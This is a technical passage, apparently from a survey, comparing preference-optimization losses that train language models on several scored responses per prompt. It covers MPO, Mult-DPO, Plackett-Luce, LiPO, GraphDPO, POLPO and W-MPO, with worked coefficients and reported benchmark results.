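MPO pushes hardest on B, the chosen response that already scores highest under the policy. The MPO loss depends only on the combined weight of the chosen responses, and because weights are exponential in the scores, a small increase in a high score adds more weight than the same increase in a low one. The total upward push is 1 − ρ, divided among the chosen responses in proportion to their current weights.

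Over many steps, this difference should affect diversity. B's implicit score starts 0.6 above C's. If each score could move independently, one gradient step of size 1 would narrow the gap to 0.55 under All-Pairs and 0.56 under Softmax, leave it unchanged under Margin, and widen it to 0.69 under MPO. If A, B and C are good but different answers, All-Pairs and Softmax tend to keep all three likely, while MPO tends to concentrate on one. In a real model the responses share parameters, so the effect will be weaker when the chosen responses are similar.

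The same property makes All-Pairs more sensitive to errors in the split. A chosen response may lag because the policy hasn't yet learned to prefer it, or because the reward model scored it too high. Of the nine pairs in the example, C against D has the largest derivative, 0.622, although its order is the least certain. The derivative for A against F, the most certain pair, is half as large. MPO is less sensitive to these errors because it can reduce its loss without raising C much. A developer who trusts the split and wants varied answers has reason to use All-Pairs or Softmax, while one who expects many wrong labels near the boundary has some reason to prefer MPO.

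### What one extreme score does

Margin and MPO can both reach a low loss while individual responses remain in the wrong order. Suppose F's implicit score falls to −10, which can easily happen to a long broken response. The average of the rejected set drops to −3.2, and Margin's loss on the prompt becomes small. D's coefficient shrinks from 0.145 to 0.011, although D still scores higher than A and C. Under All-Pairs, D's coefficient stays at 0.183, because F appears in none of D's pairs.

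MPO instead has trouble when a chosen response scores high. If B's implicit score rises to 5, the chosen set holds 98% of the weight even though the scores of A and C haven't changed. D's coefficient falls from 0.219 to 0.010, and C's falls almost to zero. Under All-Pairs and Softmax, the coefficients of A and C don't change, because those losses compare each chosen response only with rejected ones.

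### Which losses follow from a probability model

Splitting the responses into chosen and rejected sets means treating every chosen response as better than every rejected one. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact probability of this under the Plackett–Luce model. Because the order within the chosen set is unknown, the formula adds up the probabilities of all its possible orders. With eight chosen responses, that sum has 40,320 terms, but an equivalent formula needs only 256.

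In the example, the exact probability that the three chosen responses take the top three places is 6.8%. For an untrained policy it is 5%, because any of the 20 possible sets of three responses is equally likely to take those places. MPO uses a probability of 55%, which is also an exact Plackett–Luce probability, but of the weaker statement that the single best response belongs to the chosen set. One very high score in the chosen set is enough to make that likely, so B alone can make the loss low.

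With a single chosen response, Softmax and MPO are the same loss. Chen and colleagues derive this loss by adding up the probabilities of all rankings that put the chosen response first. With several chosen responses, Softmax averages the separate log-probabilities of A, B and C each beating the whole rejected set. All-Pairs averages the log-probabilities of nine two-way comparisons, each between one chosen and one rejected response. Each term comes from a probability model, but adding them treats overlapping comparisons as independent, so neither loss is the likelihood of the whole split into chosen and rejected responses.

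Margin has a different justification. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bradley–Terry model to groups of responses, with one reward per group. A group's probability is the product of its members' probabilities, but the paper replaces this product with a geometric mean so that larger groups don't get more extreme scores. The result is the difference between the groups' average implicit scores.

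This model suits properties that no single response has. If a user asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 7, but a group of varied digits is better than a group that is mostly 7s. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 such pairs of groups, in which the chosen group's numbers were evenly distributed and the rejected group's were not. They report that comparing groups works better than comparing single responses for properties such as diversity and bias. Equal coefficients for all members make sense here because the judgment was about the group, but they make less sense when the sets come from individual rewards, as in the worked example.

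Part of the benefit in Wang and colleagues' setting may come from less noisy gradients. At the start of training, the loss on a random pair from the two groups has the same expected gradient as the Margin loss. If the chosen group contains each digit once and the rejected group is mostly 7s, random pairs also lower the probability of 7 on average, but the effect varies more from step to step.

Averaging only a few responses inside the logistic function also biases the loss. If the responses are treated as a sample of everything a model might write, the loss is too high on average, because −log σ is convex. Wang and colleagues therefore also test a squared loss. Subtracting each set's sample variance, divided by the set's size, removes the bias from this loss exactly. In a simulation, the difference between the corrected and uncorrected estimates shrank as the samples grew.

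### A bound on the exact likelihood

Zhu, Steck and colleagues consider the exact probability too expensive to train on and replace it with a simpler one. They imagine drawing k times from the whole pool, where k is the number of chosen responses and each response comes up in proportion to its weight. The simpler probability is the chance of drawing every chosen response exactly once:

k! · Πᵢ sᵢ

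In the example, this is 3.5%. They prove that it never exceeds the exact probability, so its negative logarithm is an upper bound on the exact loss.

The resulting Mult-DPO loss, divided by k, gives a rejected response the coefficient sⱼ, as MPO does. A chosen response gets sᵢ − 1/k, which is −0.154 for A, −0.091 for B and −0.201 for C. The total upward push is the same as under MPO, but the largest part, about 45%, now goes to C, which has the smallest share. If B's share grew beyond a third, its coefficient would become positive and training would push this good response down. The split doesn't specify an order among the chosen responses, yet the loss is lowest when they all have equal implicit scores.

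Even when chosen and rejected responses are perfectly separated, the simpler probability doesn't approach 1, because the imagined draws can repeat a response. With three chosen responses, it can't exceed 6/27, or 22%. Zhu, Steck and colleagues show that the bound is tighter when rejected responses have more weight, so it loosens as training pushes them down. For language models with only a few chosen responses per prompt, the exact formula may be a practical alternative, since computing 256 terms takes almost no time compared with a pass through the model. However, the terms alternate in sign, so adding them requires careful arithmetic. Zhu, Steck and colleagues computed the exact loss only for examples with at most three chosen items, and there were too few of these examples to compare test results meaningfully.

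### Whether the derivation predicts performance

Recommendation gives the most favourable evidence for losses with a sound derivation. Zhu, Steck and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to recommend books, films and answers to requests on Reddit. They measured NDCG@5, which is higher when the right items appear near the top of the first five. The results for the model with 3 billion parameters are:

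| Loss | Chosen items per example | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| Margin | One | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.098 |
| Softmax (S-DPO) | One | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| All-Pairs | Several | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | Several | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

With one chosen item, Softmax beats Margin on all three datasets, as expected from its exact derivation. All-Pairs ignores the dependence between pairs but still beats Softmax, probably because it uses all the chosen items. Mult-DPO clearly beats All-Pairs on Reddit, where examples have the most chosen items. Its lead on Goodreads is about one or two standard errors.

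These items are short titles from a fixed catalogue, and a user's liked films are reliable labels, whereas sampled answers to an open-ended prompt are longer and their labels are less certain. In a controlled comparison on language models, Leng and colleagues found that All-Pairs, Margin, Softmax and MPO performed about equally well. How well a loss is derived is therefore more useful for explaining what it does with a given set of scores than for predicting which model will be best.

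### An early comparison of pairing schemes

In *MPPO*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earlier comparisons of ways to combine the four UltraFeedback responses to each prompt. They trained a Llama-3-8B model without a reference model and replaced the implicit score with p, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1.

The schemes differ in which pairs they form and in whether they apply the logistic function to each pair's difference separately or to the sum of the differences. When the best response is the only chosen one, applying it separately gives All-Pairs up to a constant factor. Applying it to the sum gives −log σ(3p_best − Σⱼ pⱼ), which is Margin with the difference multiplied by three.

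| Scheme | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.62 | 3.3% |
| DPO | 5.93 | 15.9% |
| Best against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1% |
| Best against three others, separate | 5.84 | 5.1% |
| Best against three others, merged | 6.16 | 21.6% |
| All six ranked pairs, separate | 5.72 | 14.6% |
| All six ranked pairs, merged | 5.77 | 7.8% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that a developer should merge all the rejected responses and keep a single chosen one. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. Only one of the four schemes that use more than two responses beat the single pair. Its advantage may come from the factor of three, because p_best − pⱼ cannot exceed 1 and tripling it acts like raising β from 1 to 3. Testing a single pair with the same multiplier would have shown whether it does.

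The gap between 5.1% and 21.6% on Arena-Hard is also suspicious, because Xie and colleagues describe the two schemes' training curves as broadly similar, with average likelihoods only about 0.05 apart. A difference in answer length or learning rate could have contributed. The researchers adjusted only the learning rate and reported one score per scheme on each benchmark.

Adding all six pairs from four ranked responses gives 3p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − 3p₄, where p₁ is the term for the highest-reward response and p₄ the term for the lowest. The loss therefore pushes up the second-best response, but only a third as strongly as the best. This scheme performed poorly, which Xie and colleagues take as a reason to use only one chosen response. The results for MPO are evidence against that conclusion.

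### The results reported for MPO

Gupta and colleagues first trained base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the existing UltraFeedback responses. They included a version of MPO that compares one chosen response with all the others, which is identical to Softmax in this case. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Loss | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
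|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6% | 12.7% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| MPO, one chosen | 15.2% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| MPO, several chosen | 18.4% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 18.4% |

Adding rejected responses alone didn't help. The version with one chosen response did worse than DPO in three of the four columns. With several chosen responses, MPO gained 1.5 to 1.8 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and almost nothing on Arena-Hard. The table suggests that the extra chosen responses were the useful part, though the differences are small for single training runs. (A further version, which also weights responses by their rewards, scored about two points higher on AlpacaEval 2.)

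The on-policy results look much stronger. They use the instruct versions of both models, with a Skywork reward model as scorer. Llama reached 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.3% and 32.6% for DPO. Mistral reached 28.2% and 22.7%, compared with 26.8% and 16.3% for DPO.

However, Gupta and colleagues took the DPO figures from Meng and colleagues, who used a small ranking model as scorer. With the stronger reward model mentioned earlier, DPO on a single pair reached 48.2% with Llama, less than a point below MPO. Most of the 8.7-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 could therefore come from better scoring. In an experiment with three rounds of fresh sampling, MPO took Llama to 53.8%, against 38.8% for a rival method called SPPO, but the same caution applies because the SPPO figures also come from that method's own paper.

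Two further experiments consider the extra data and training time that more responses require. With Mistral-7B, MPO trained on a quarter of the prompts had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on half of them. If MPO uses four responses per prompt and DPO two, both runs train on the same number of responses, so this result supports using more responses to fewer prompts when the total number of responses is fixed. MPO also did better at every checkpoint when both methods had the same training time. Neither comparison counts the work of generating and scoring the pool of responses. That work is already done when the responses come from an existing dataset, but a developer who samples them from the policy must still do it.

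## How to use a ranking of the responses

Losses defined on a chosen set and a rejected set ignore the order within each set. In the worked example, they treat A, B and C as equally good, although the reward model scored them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The full ranking, A over B over C over D over E over F, contains 15 ordered pairs, of which nine are between the two sets and six are within them. Those six pairs matter to a developer who wants the best answer and not just an acceptable one, because a loss on sets does not train the policy to favor A over C.

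The pairs inside the sets are also the ones a scorer is most likely to get wrong. If 60% of the variance in rewards reflects real quality, as in the earlier examples, the reward model should misorder about 10% of the nine pairs between the sets, but 25% of the six pairs inside them. Training on a ranking therefore requires a more accurate scorer than training on two sets.

### The Plackett–Luce loss

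Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of its successive choices, each made among the responses that remain. As in DPO, implicit scores can replace rewards because the prompt-dependent term cancels. With uₖ for the implicit score of the response in place k, and K responses in all,

P(ranking) = Πₖ exp(uₖ) / [exp(uₖ) + exp(uₖ₊₁) + … + exp(u_K)]

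L = −log P(ranking) = Σₖ (log [exp(uₖ) + … + exp(u_K)] − uₖ)

The last choice has only one candidate, so its probability is one, and six responses give five terms. In the example, the six values of exp(u) add up to 6.82. A's value is 1.22, or 17.9% of the total, so the first term is −log 0.179 = 1.72. Without A, the remaining values add up to 5.59, and B's share is 29.5%. The later terms are calculated the same way.

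| Response picked | Candidates left | Probability | Loss term | Term for an untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 17.9% | 1.719 | 1.792 |
| B | 5 | 29.5% | 1.222 | 1.609 |
| C | 4 | 22.9% | 1.473 | 1.386 |
| D | 3 | 49.1% | 0.712 | 1.099 |
| E | 2 | 64.6% | 0.437 | 0.693 |
| Total | | 0.38% | 5.563 | 6.579 |

The choice of A contributes most to the loss, mainly because A is chosen from six candidates. The last column better shows what the policy has got wrong. Only the choice of C has a larger loss than it would under an untrained policy, because D and E both have higher implicit scores than C.

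A response takes part in every choice up to the one that removes it. Its coefficient is the sum of its probabilities of winning those choices, minus 1 unless it comes last. The coefficients are −0.821 for A, −0.463 for B, −0.476 for C, +0.354 for D, +0.553 for E and +0.853 for F. F receives almost half of the downward push because it loses all five choices, even though the policy already ranks it last. Under an untrained policy, F's coefficient is 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.45, about three quarters of the downward push. In a pool of 32 responses, the last response's coefficient would start at 3.06. Since the worst response in a large pool makes a poor rejected response in DPO, it seems wise to drop the lowest-scoring responses before applying this loss to a large pool.

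The calculation uses only the order of the rewards. If C had scored 0.79 and D 0.31, every number above would be the same. Swapping C and D by mistake therefore does the same harm whether their rewards are close or far apart, but the mistake is much more likely when they are close. Its probability is 36% for the actual rewards and 5% for 0.79 and 0.31. The swap changes D's coefficient from +0.354 to −0.136, so training raises a response that it would otherwise lower.

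In principle, the model allows for such mistakes. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) shows that its rankings can equivalently be generated by adding independent random noise from one fixed distribution to every score and then sorting. If many people ranked near-equal responses such as C and D, both orders would appear and their effects on training would largely cancel. But a reward model produces one order, and training repeats it in every epoch.

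### PRO and LiPO

The paper that introduced DPO mentions the Plackett–Luce version but doesn't test it. Song and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO). *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that learning to order a list is a long-standing problem in search engine research, and tests several losses from that field on language models.

Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, adds up the DPO loss over all ordered pairs but gives each pair a weight:

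Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/D(τᵢ) − 1/D(τⱼ)|

The gain G = 2^reward − 1 measures how good a response is. The rank τ is its place when the responses are sorted by the policy's current implicit scores, and dividing by the discount D(τ) = log₂(1 + τ) makes the top places count most. If two responses swapped places, a standard ranking metric would change by the difference in their gains times the difference in their values of 1/D(τ). In the example, the policy's order is B, D, A, E, C, F.

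| Pair | Difference in gain | Current ranks | Difference in discount | Weight | Weight × DPO coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over F | 0.866 − 0.149 = 0.717 | 3 and 6 | 0.500 − 0.356 = 0.144 | 0.103 | 0.032 |
| C over D | 0.516 − 0.414 = 0.102 | 5 and 2 | 0.631 − 0.387 = 0.244 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

Without weights, the pair C over D gets twice the push of A over F, because the policy has C and D in the wrong order. With weights it gets half as much, because C and D have nearly equal rewards. Since B is in first place, the discount gives the largest weights to pairs in which B should beat a poor response, up to 0.381 for B over F. Over all 15 pairs, B gets twice the upward push of A. LiPO-λ thus works mainly to keep a good response in first place, and it makes little difference whether that response is A or B.

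Liu, Qin and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a T5 model with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. A large language model then compared the outputs with reference texts, and human raters picked the best of the three models' outputs.

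| Loss on eight responses | Summaries, model judge | Dialogue, model judge | Summaries, humans' first choice | Dialogue, humans' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett–Luce (PRO) | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

The full ranking likelihood (the Plackett–Luce loss) did no better than treating all pairs alike. Liu, Qin and colleagues fault it for ignoring the sizes of the labels and forcing an order on ties. LiPO-λ did better, although on summaries its lead with the model judge is about the size of the margin of error, so the evidence for its advantage there comes from the human ratings. It was the only loss that improved steadily with longer lists.

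LiPO-λ, DPO and Plackett–Luce were also trained on human rankings of three responses per prompt from OpenAssistant, where no scores were available. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. With 155 test prompts, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two or three answers.

### Training on the ranking metric itself

LiPO-λ's weights are based on discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the sum of G/D(τ) over all responses. Dividing DCG by its highest possible value gives NDCG, which equals 1 for a perfect order. The policy's order in the example has an NDCG of 0.935. Even the reverse of the right order would score 0.690, because rewards between 0 and 1 produce gains that do not differ much.

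Gradient descent can't optimize NDCG directly. A small change in the implicit scores usually leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and when two responses do swap, the metric jumps. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) tried two smooth substitutes in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, a method they later renamed Permutative Preference Alignment.

ApproxNDCG replaces each rank with a sum of logistic functions:

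τ̂ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ σ(α(uⱼ − uᵢ))

where the sum runs over the other responses. Each one that scores far above response i adds almost 1 to its rank, and each one far below adds almost nothing. With α = 1, A's soft rank is 3.31, and as α grows it approaches the true rank of 3. NeuralNDCG, which they chose for their method, softens the sorting step instead. It fills a table with the degree to which each response occupies each rank, scales the table so that every row and column adds up to one, and uses it to assign gains to ranks. A temperature controls how closely the table approximates a real sort.

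Zhao and colleagues combined the four UltraFeedback responses per prompt with five from a Llama-3-8B model, scored them with ArmoRM and kept eight. For Mistral-7B, they measured win rates against the model before preference training, using two reward models as well as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and averaged the results. The average win rate was 80.9% with the NeuralNDCG loss, 80.7% with LiPO-λ's weighting, 79.4% with the Plackett–Luce loss, 78.3% with DPO on all pairs, 77.5% with ApproxNDCG and 67.4% with DPO on the best-versus-worst pair.

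The large gap is between the single pair and everything else, and part of it may reflect a poor rejected response, since the lowest-scoring answer often comes from a much weaker model. The choice among losses that use all eight responses matters far less, and the 0.1-point difference between the top two is negligible. Zhao and colleagues also found that closer approximations of NDCG tended to produce worse models. They suggest that a precise approximation has flat stretches with no gradient and pushes apart the scores of good, nearly equal responses. Whatever the reason, the result weakens the case for NDCG as the right quantity to optimise, and the smoothness of the substitute seems to matter at least as much.

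### Breaking a ranking into pairs

DPO on all pairs is a form of rank breaking, which splits a ranking into pairwise comparisons and treats them as independent. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, but whether ignoring this distorts the estimated scores depends on which pairs the developer keeps.

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true scores as the number of rankings grows. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that, for full Plackett–Luce rankings, an estimator that keeps all pairs is consistent. This holds because the chance that one response ranks anywhere above another depends only on their two scores, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model, so each pair is a fair comparison by itself. Dependence between pairs affects only how quickly the estimate converges.

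Comparing only neighbours in the ranking gives consistent estimates only if all responses are equally good. In general, for consistency, a pipeline that compares the response at a given rank with any lower response must compare it with all of them. Khetan and Oh give those comparisons equal weight. To see the effect with three responses, let exp(r) be 4 for X and 1 for Y and Z, so that X truly beats Y 80% of the time.

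| Pairs kept from each ranking | Share of kept X–Y pairs that X wins |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 80% |
| Best against each of the others | 80% |
| Neighbours only | 74% |
| Each of the top two against the last | 88% |
| Best against worst | 91% |

Using only pairs of neighbours in the ranking understates X's lead over Y because it leaves out the rankings in which X comes first and Y last. The best-versus-worst rule exaggerates the lead because it keeps only those rankings and the ones in which Y comes first and X last. DPO on best-versus-worst pairs would push the difference in implicit scores towards log 10 ≈ 2.3, when the true difference is log 4 ≈ 1.4. All-Pairs on a chosen and a rejected set also exaggerates the lead whenever the chosen set has more than one member.

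These results don't apply to rankings by a reward model. A reward model always ranks X above Y, so no finite difference in scores fits its rankings, whichever pairs the developer keeps. The distortion is a practical concern mainly when people rank the responses.

Consistent methods can also differ in accuracy when data is limited. Zhu and colleagues showed that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. On simulated rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found their all-pairs estimator as accurate as the full likelihood and much faster to compute. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the Plackett–Luce model fits badly, the full likelihood converged faster. But they treated the full-likelihood estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the truth, which favours that method.

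In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, the M-AUPO paper, Lee and colleagues found the opposite: breaking rankings into pairs took less computation and gave better results than using the full likelihood. The saving comes from the step that chooses which responses to have ranked, where the full likelihood requires an average over possible rankings but pairs allow an exact calculation. Parameter updates take more work with pairs, by a factor of K. A developer who already has a scored pool doesn't need the selection step, so this saving doesn't apply. The paper's learner also has linear rewards, unlike a language model.

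Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained reward models on the same rankings with either the full likelihood or all implied pairs. The rankings came from a vision-language model, which ranked three to five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. In two of three tasks, one of these methods had the highest success rate among those that learn from preferences, but neither was consistently the best.

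In the language-model experiments on LiPO and NDCG, model-judged win rates differ by at most about two points between pairs and the full likelihood, and neither method is consistently ahead. Pairs may have the advantage of putting less of the downward push on the worst response. With an untrained policy and six responses, the worst response, F, receives 56% of that push with pairs and 76% with the full likelihood.

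### Ties and tiers

Many scorers can't produce a full ranking. For example, an annotator may order only the best few responses. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2026) includes this case in a general likelihood framework for choices and rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, the loss then includes only the terms for the ranked responses. If the annotator ranks A first and B second and leaves the rest unordered, the loss is the sum of the first two terms, 2.94.

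If the developer treats rewards within 0.1 of each other as tied, the six responses form three tiers: A and B, then C and D, then E and F. Eight full rankings agree with these tiers, and their Plackett–Luce probabilities add up to 2.8%, compared with 0.38% for the single ranking. Under Khetan and Oh's criterion, a response is usable only if every other response is known to rank above or below it. No selection of pairs from these tiers gives a consistent estimate of the scores, because each of the six responses is tied with another.

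For two sets, Mult-DPO replaces the sum over all orders of the chosen responses with a simpler lower bound, and the method extends to tiers. Zhu, Steck and colleagues apply the bound at each boundary in turn, comparing the top tier with everything below it, then the next tier with the remainder. In the example this gives 1.5% instead of 2.8%, a difference of 0.61 in the loss, which their theorem guarantees is at most 1.48 here. They tested the extension on film recommendation with four tiers of MovieLens ratings. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, NDCG@5 rose from 0.065 with two sets to 0.073 with four tiers, a gain of two to four standard errors. The extra tiers contain real information because users' star ratings are judgments of degree, but tiers cut from a reward model's scores may contain less.

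GraphDPO, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, represents preferences as a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response that beats at least one other contributes one term, the negative log of its chance of being the best among itself and the responses it beats, and the loss averages these terms:

ℓᵢ = log [exp(uᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)] − uᵢ, with j running over the responses that i beats

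For the three tiers, A competes with C, D, E and F but not with B. The probabilities for A, B, C and D multiply to 1.3%, but this is not the probability of the tiers, because the four contests overlap. Without ties, the loss is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by the number of terms. Declaring C and D tied cuts D's share of the downward push from 20% to 3%, because the loss no longer pushes C above D.

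Liu, Sun and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models during training and tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS).

| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best versus worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Plackett–Luce (PRO) | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
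| MPO | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

On the two mathematics tests, answers are right or wrong, so the graph has only two tiers. GraphDPO's main loss is then identical to the Softmax loss on a chosen and a rejected set. Its lead over PRO supports the claim that imposing an invented order on equally correct answers does harm. But MPO doesn't impose such an order either, and it still scores 2.4 and 2.9 points below GraphDPO, even though Leng and colleagues found Softmax and MPO about equally good. Part of GraphDPO's lead may come from something else in the training setup, such as the penalty it adds to its loss for moving away from the reference model.

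APPS is better for testing a graph because a program can pass only some of its tests, but even on APPS, only 18% of prompts produced three or more tiers. The gain over the untrained model was 17 points on prompts with two tiers and 36 points on those with at least four. The larger gain may mean that more tiers give the model more to learn from, but prompts with many partly correct programs may also be easier to improve on with any method.

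### Partial orders from several tests

Sorting programs into tiers by the share of tests they pass still forces some doubtful comparisons. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 ranks above one that passes only test 3, although each passes a test the other fails. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) orders two responses only when one passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. Its method, POLPO, maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all full rankings that agree with this partial order.

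If one program passes tests 1 and 2, a second passes only test 1, and a third passes only test 3, we know only that the first ranks above the second. Three full rankings are consistent with that comparison, and their probabilities add up to the ordinary DPO probability for the pair, so the third program does not affect the loss. With several comparisons, the sum no longer splits into pairs, but an algorithm that works through subsets of responses computes it exactly. Eight responses have 256 subsets, compared with 40,320 rankings, and the calculation added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments.

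A small synthetic task shows why the partial order can help. A policy fills three slots in a program that must label the multiples of two numbers, and each input from 1 to 60 is a separate test. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples for all three pairs of numbers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with a reward for complete success never reached 90% in 512,000 samples. GRPO succeeded in seven of 15 runs when the reward was the share of tests passed. For the numbers 3 and 11, that version passed 98% of the tests on average after 153,600 samples, but it had a 0.03% chance of handling 33, the one input divisible by both. Rewarding the pass rate gives little credit for handling a rare case like this, even though a correct program must handle it.

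The language-model experiments use short Python problems (MBPP) and instructions with several checkable constraints (IFM5 and MulDimIF). Each figure is the share of prompts for which a response passed every check, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on pass rate | 42.5% | 66.6% | 57.1% | 89.1% |
| GraphDPO | 41.3% | 65.9% | 59.6% | 89.7% |
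| DPO on all ordered pairs | 39.7% | 66.3% | 61.0% | 89.0% |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 90.1% |

The last three methods use the same partial order, so the bottom two rows compare rank breaking with the exact likelihood on the same kind of supervision. The exact likelihood is clearly better for the small model on MBPP, where it leads by five points. Elsewhere it leads by 0.3 to 1.7 points. This agrees with the theory that breaking a general partial order into pairs does harm, unlike breaking a full ranking into all its pairs, though the harm is often small in practice.

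GraphDPO did worse than GRPO on MBPP in Yamashita and colleagues' experiments, but it beat GRPO by four points on APPS in the original GraphDPO paper by Liu, Sun and colleagues. The two papers used different base models. Yamashita and colleagues also gave GraphDPO the partial order, whereas Liu, Sun and colleagues had tested it only on tiers by pass rate. In both papers the newly proposed method came out best overall, so neither result shows how GraphDPO and GRPO would rank under equal tuning.

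POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response beats another, and such groups become more common as the number of tests grows. If two programs each have an independent 50% chance of passing each test, one beats the other 59% of the time with three tests but only 11% with ten. The decline should be slower in practice, because a program that handles one input usually handles similar ones. A group of eight responses also contains 28 pairs, so one response probably beats the other in at least a few of them.

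## How to weight responses by their scores

A ranking records which of two responses is better, but not by how much. A loss that uses the sizes of the rewards can give a doubtful comparison, such as C over D in the worked example, less influence than a clear one, such as A over F. But it is also sensitive to the reward model's scale and small errors. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but increases the difference between A and F from 0.7 to 7. An error of 0.05 in E's reward wouldn't change the ranking either, but it would change the coefficients of any loss that uses the rewards directly.

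### Adding the distance from the average reward

W-MPO is the weighted version of MPO. Gupta and colleagues keep the split at the average reward and the loss on the combined weights of the two sets, and change only the score that goes into it:

u′ = u + α · |r − r̄|

Here r̄ is the average reward for the prompt and α sets the strength of the new term. Since MPO gives each response the weight exp(u), the new term multiplies that weight by exp(α·|r − r̄|). F's reward is 0.35 from the average and D's is 0.05 from it, so with α = 1 their weights are multiplied by 1.42 and 1.05.

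The *AMPO* preprint gives a similar term without the absolute value, α · (r − r̄), which raises the weight of good responses and lowers that of bad ones. The table shows both versions for the worked example, with all six responses and α = 1.

| Response | Distance from average | MPO | Absolute distance | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | +0.35 | −0.144 | −0.155 | −0.126 |
| B (chosen) | +0.25 | −0.195 | −0.190 | −0.154 |
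| C (chosen) | +0.05 | −0.107 | −0.085 | −0.069 |
| D (rejected) | −0.05 | +0.219 | +0.186 | +0.192 |
| E (rejected) | −0.25 | +0.147 | +0.152 | +0.105 |
| F (rejected) | −0.35 | +0.081 | +0.092 | +0.052 |

The absolute distance moves some of the push from C and D to A, E and F. This makes sense if the scorer may have ranked C and D in the wrong order, but it also weakens the correction of D.

The signed distance lowers every coefficient, and F's falls the most in proportion. It adds to the scores of the chosen responses and subtracts from those of the rejected ones, so the loss is computed as if the policy separated the two sets more than it does. For the single pair A and F, the signed term adds the full reward difference of 0.7 to the difference in implicit scores, and the size of the coefficients drops from 0.310 to 0.182. A larger reward difference would shrink them further. Subtracting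 the reward difference instead would raise the coefficients to 0.475. The absolute distance has no effect on a single pair, because both responses lie equally far from their average, so W-MPO on two responses is the same as DPO.

The weaker push on bad responses may not be a property of AMPO, because the published formulas are inconsistent. The MPO paper uses the absolute distance in its main text and code but the signed distance in an appendix, and a misprint in AMPO's pseudocode makes the term zero. AMPO takes its loss from *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), which dropped the reference model. *REFA* is mainly concerned with length. Dividing log-probabilities by length lets a model lower the loss by shortening low-quality responses, and *REFA* counters this by controlling the probability of the token that ends a response. An earlier version of the paper describes its reward weighting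 as a way to emphasise high-quality responses. Both formulas do that within the chosen set, so the description doesn't show whether the distance should be signed or absolute. Anyone implementing the loss should calculate the coefficient of one very bad response and check that it moves in the intended direction.

W-MPO did somewhat better than MPO on AlpacaEval 2. With on-policy responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 49.0% to 52.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 28.2% to 29.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each score. With the existing UltraFeedback responses, W-MPO gained about two points on AlpacaEval 2 but showed no similar gain on Arena-Hard, where Mistral went from 13.2% to 12.8% and Llama from 18.4% to 18.5%.

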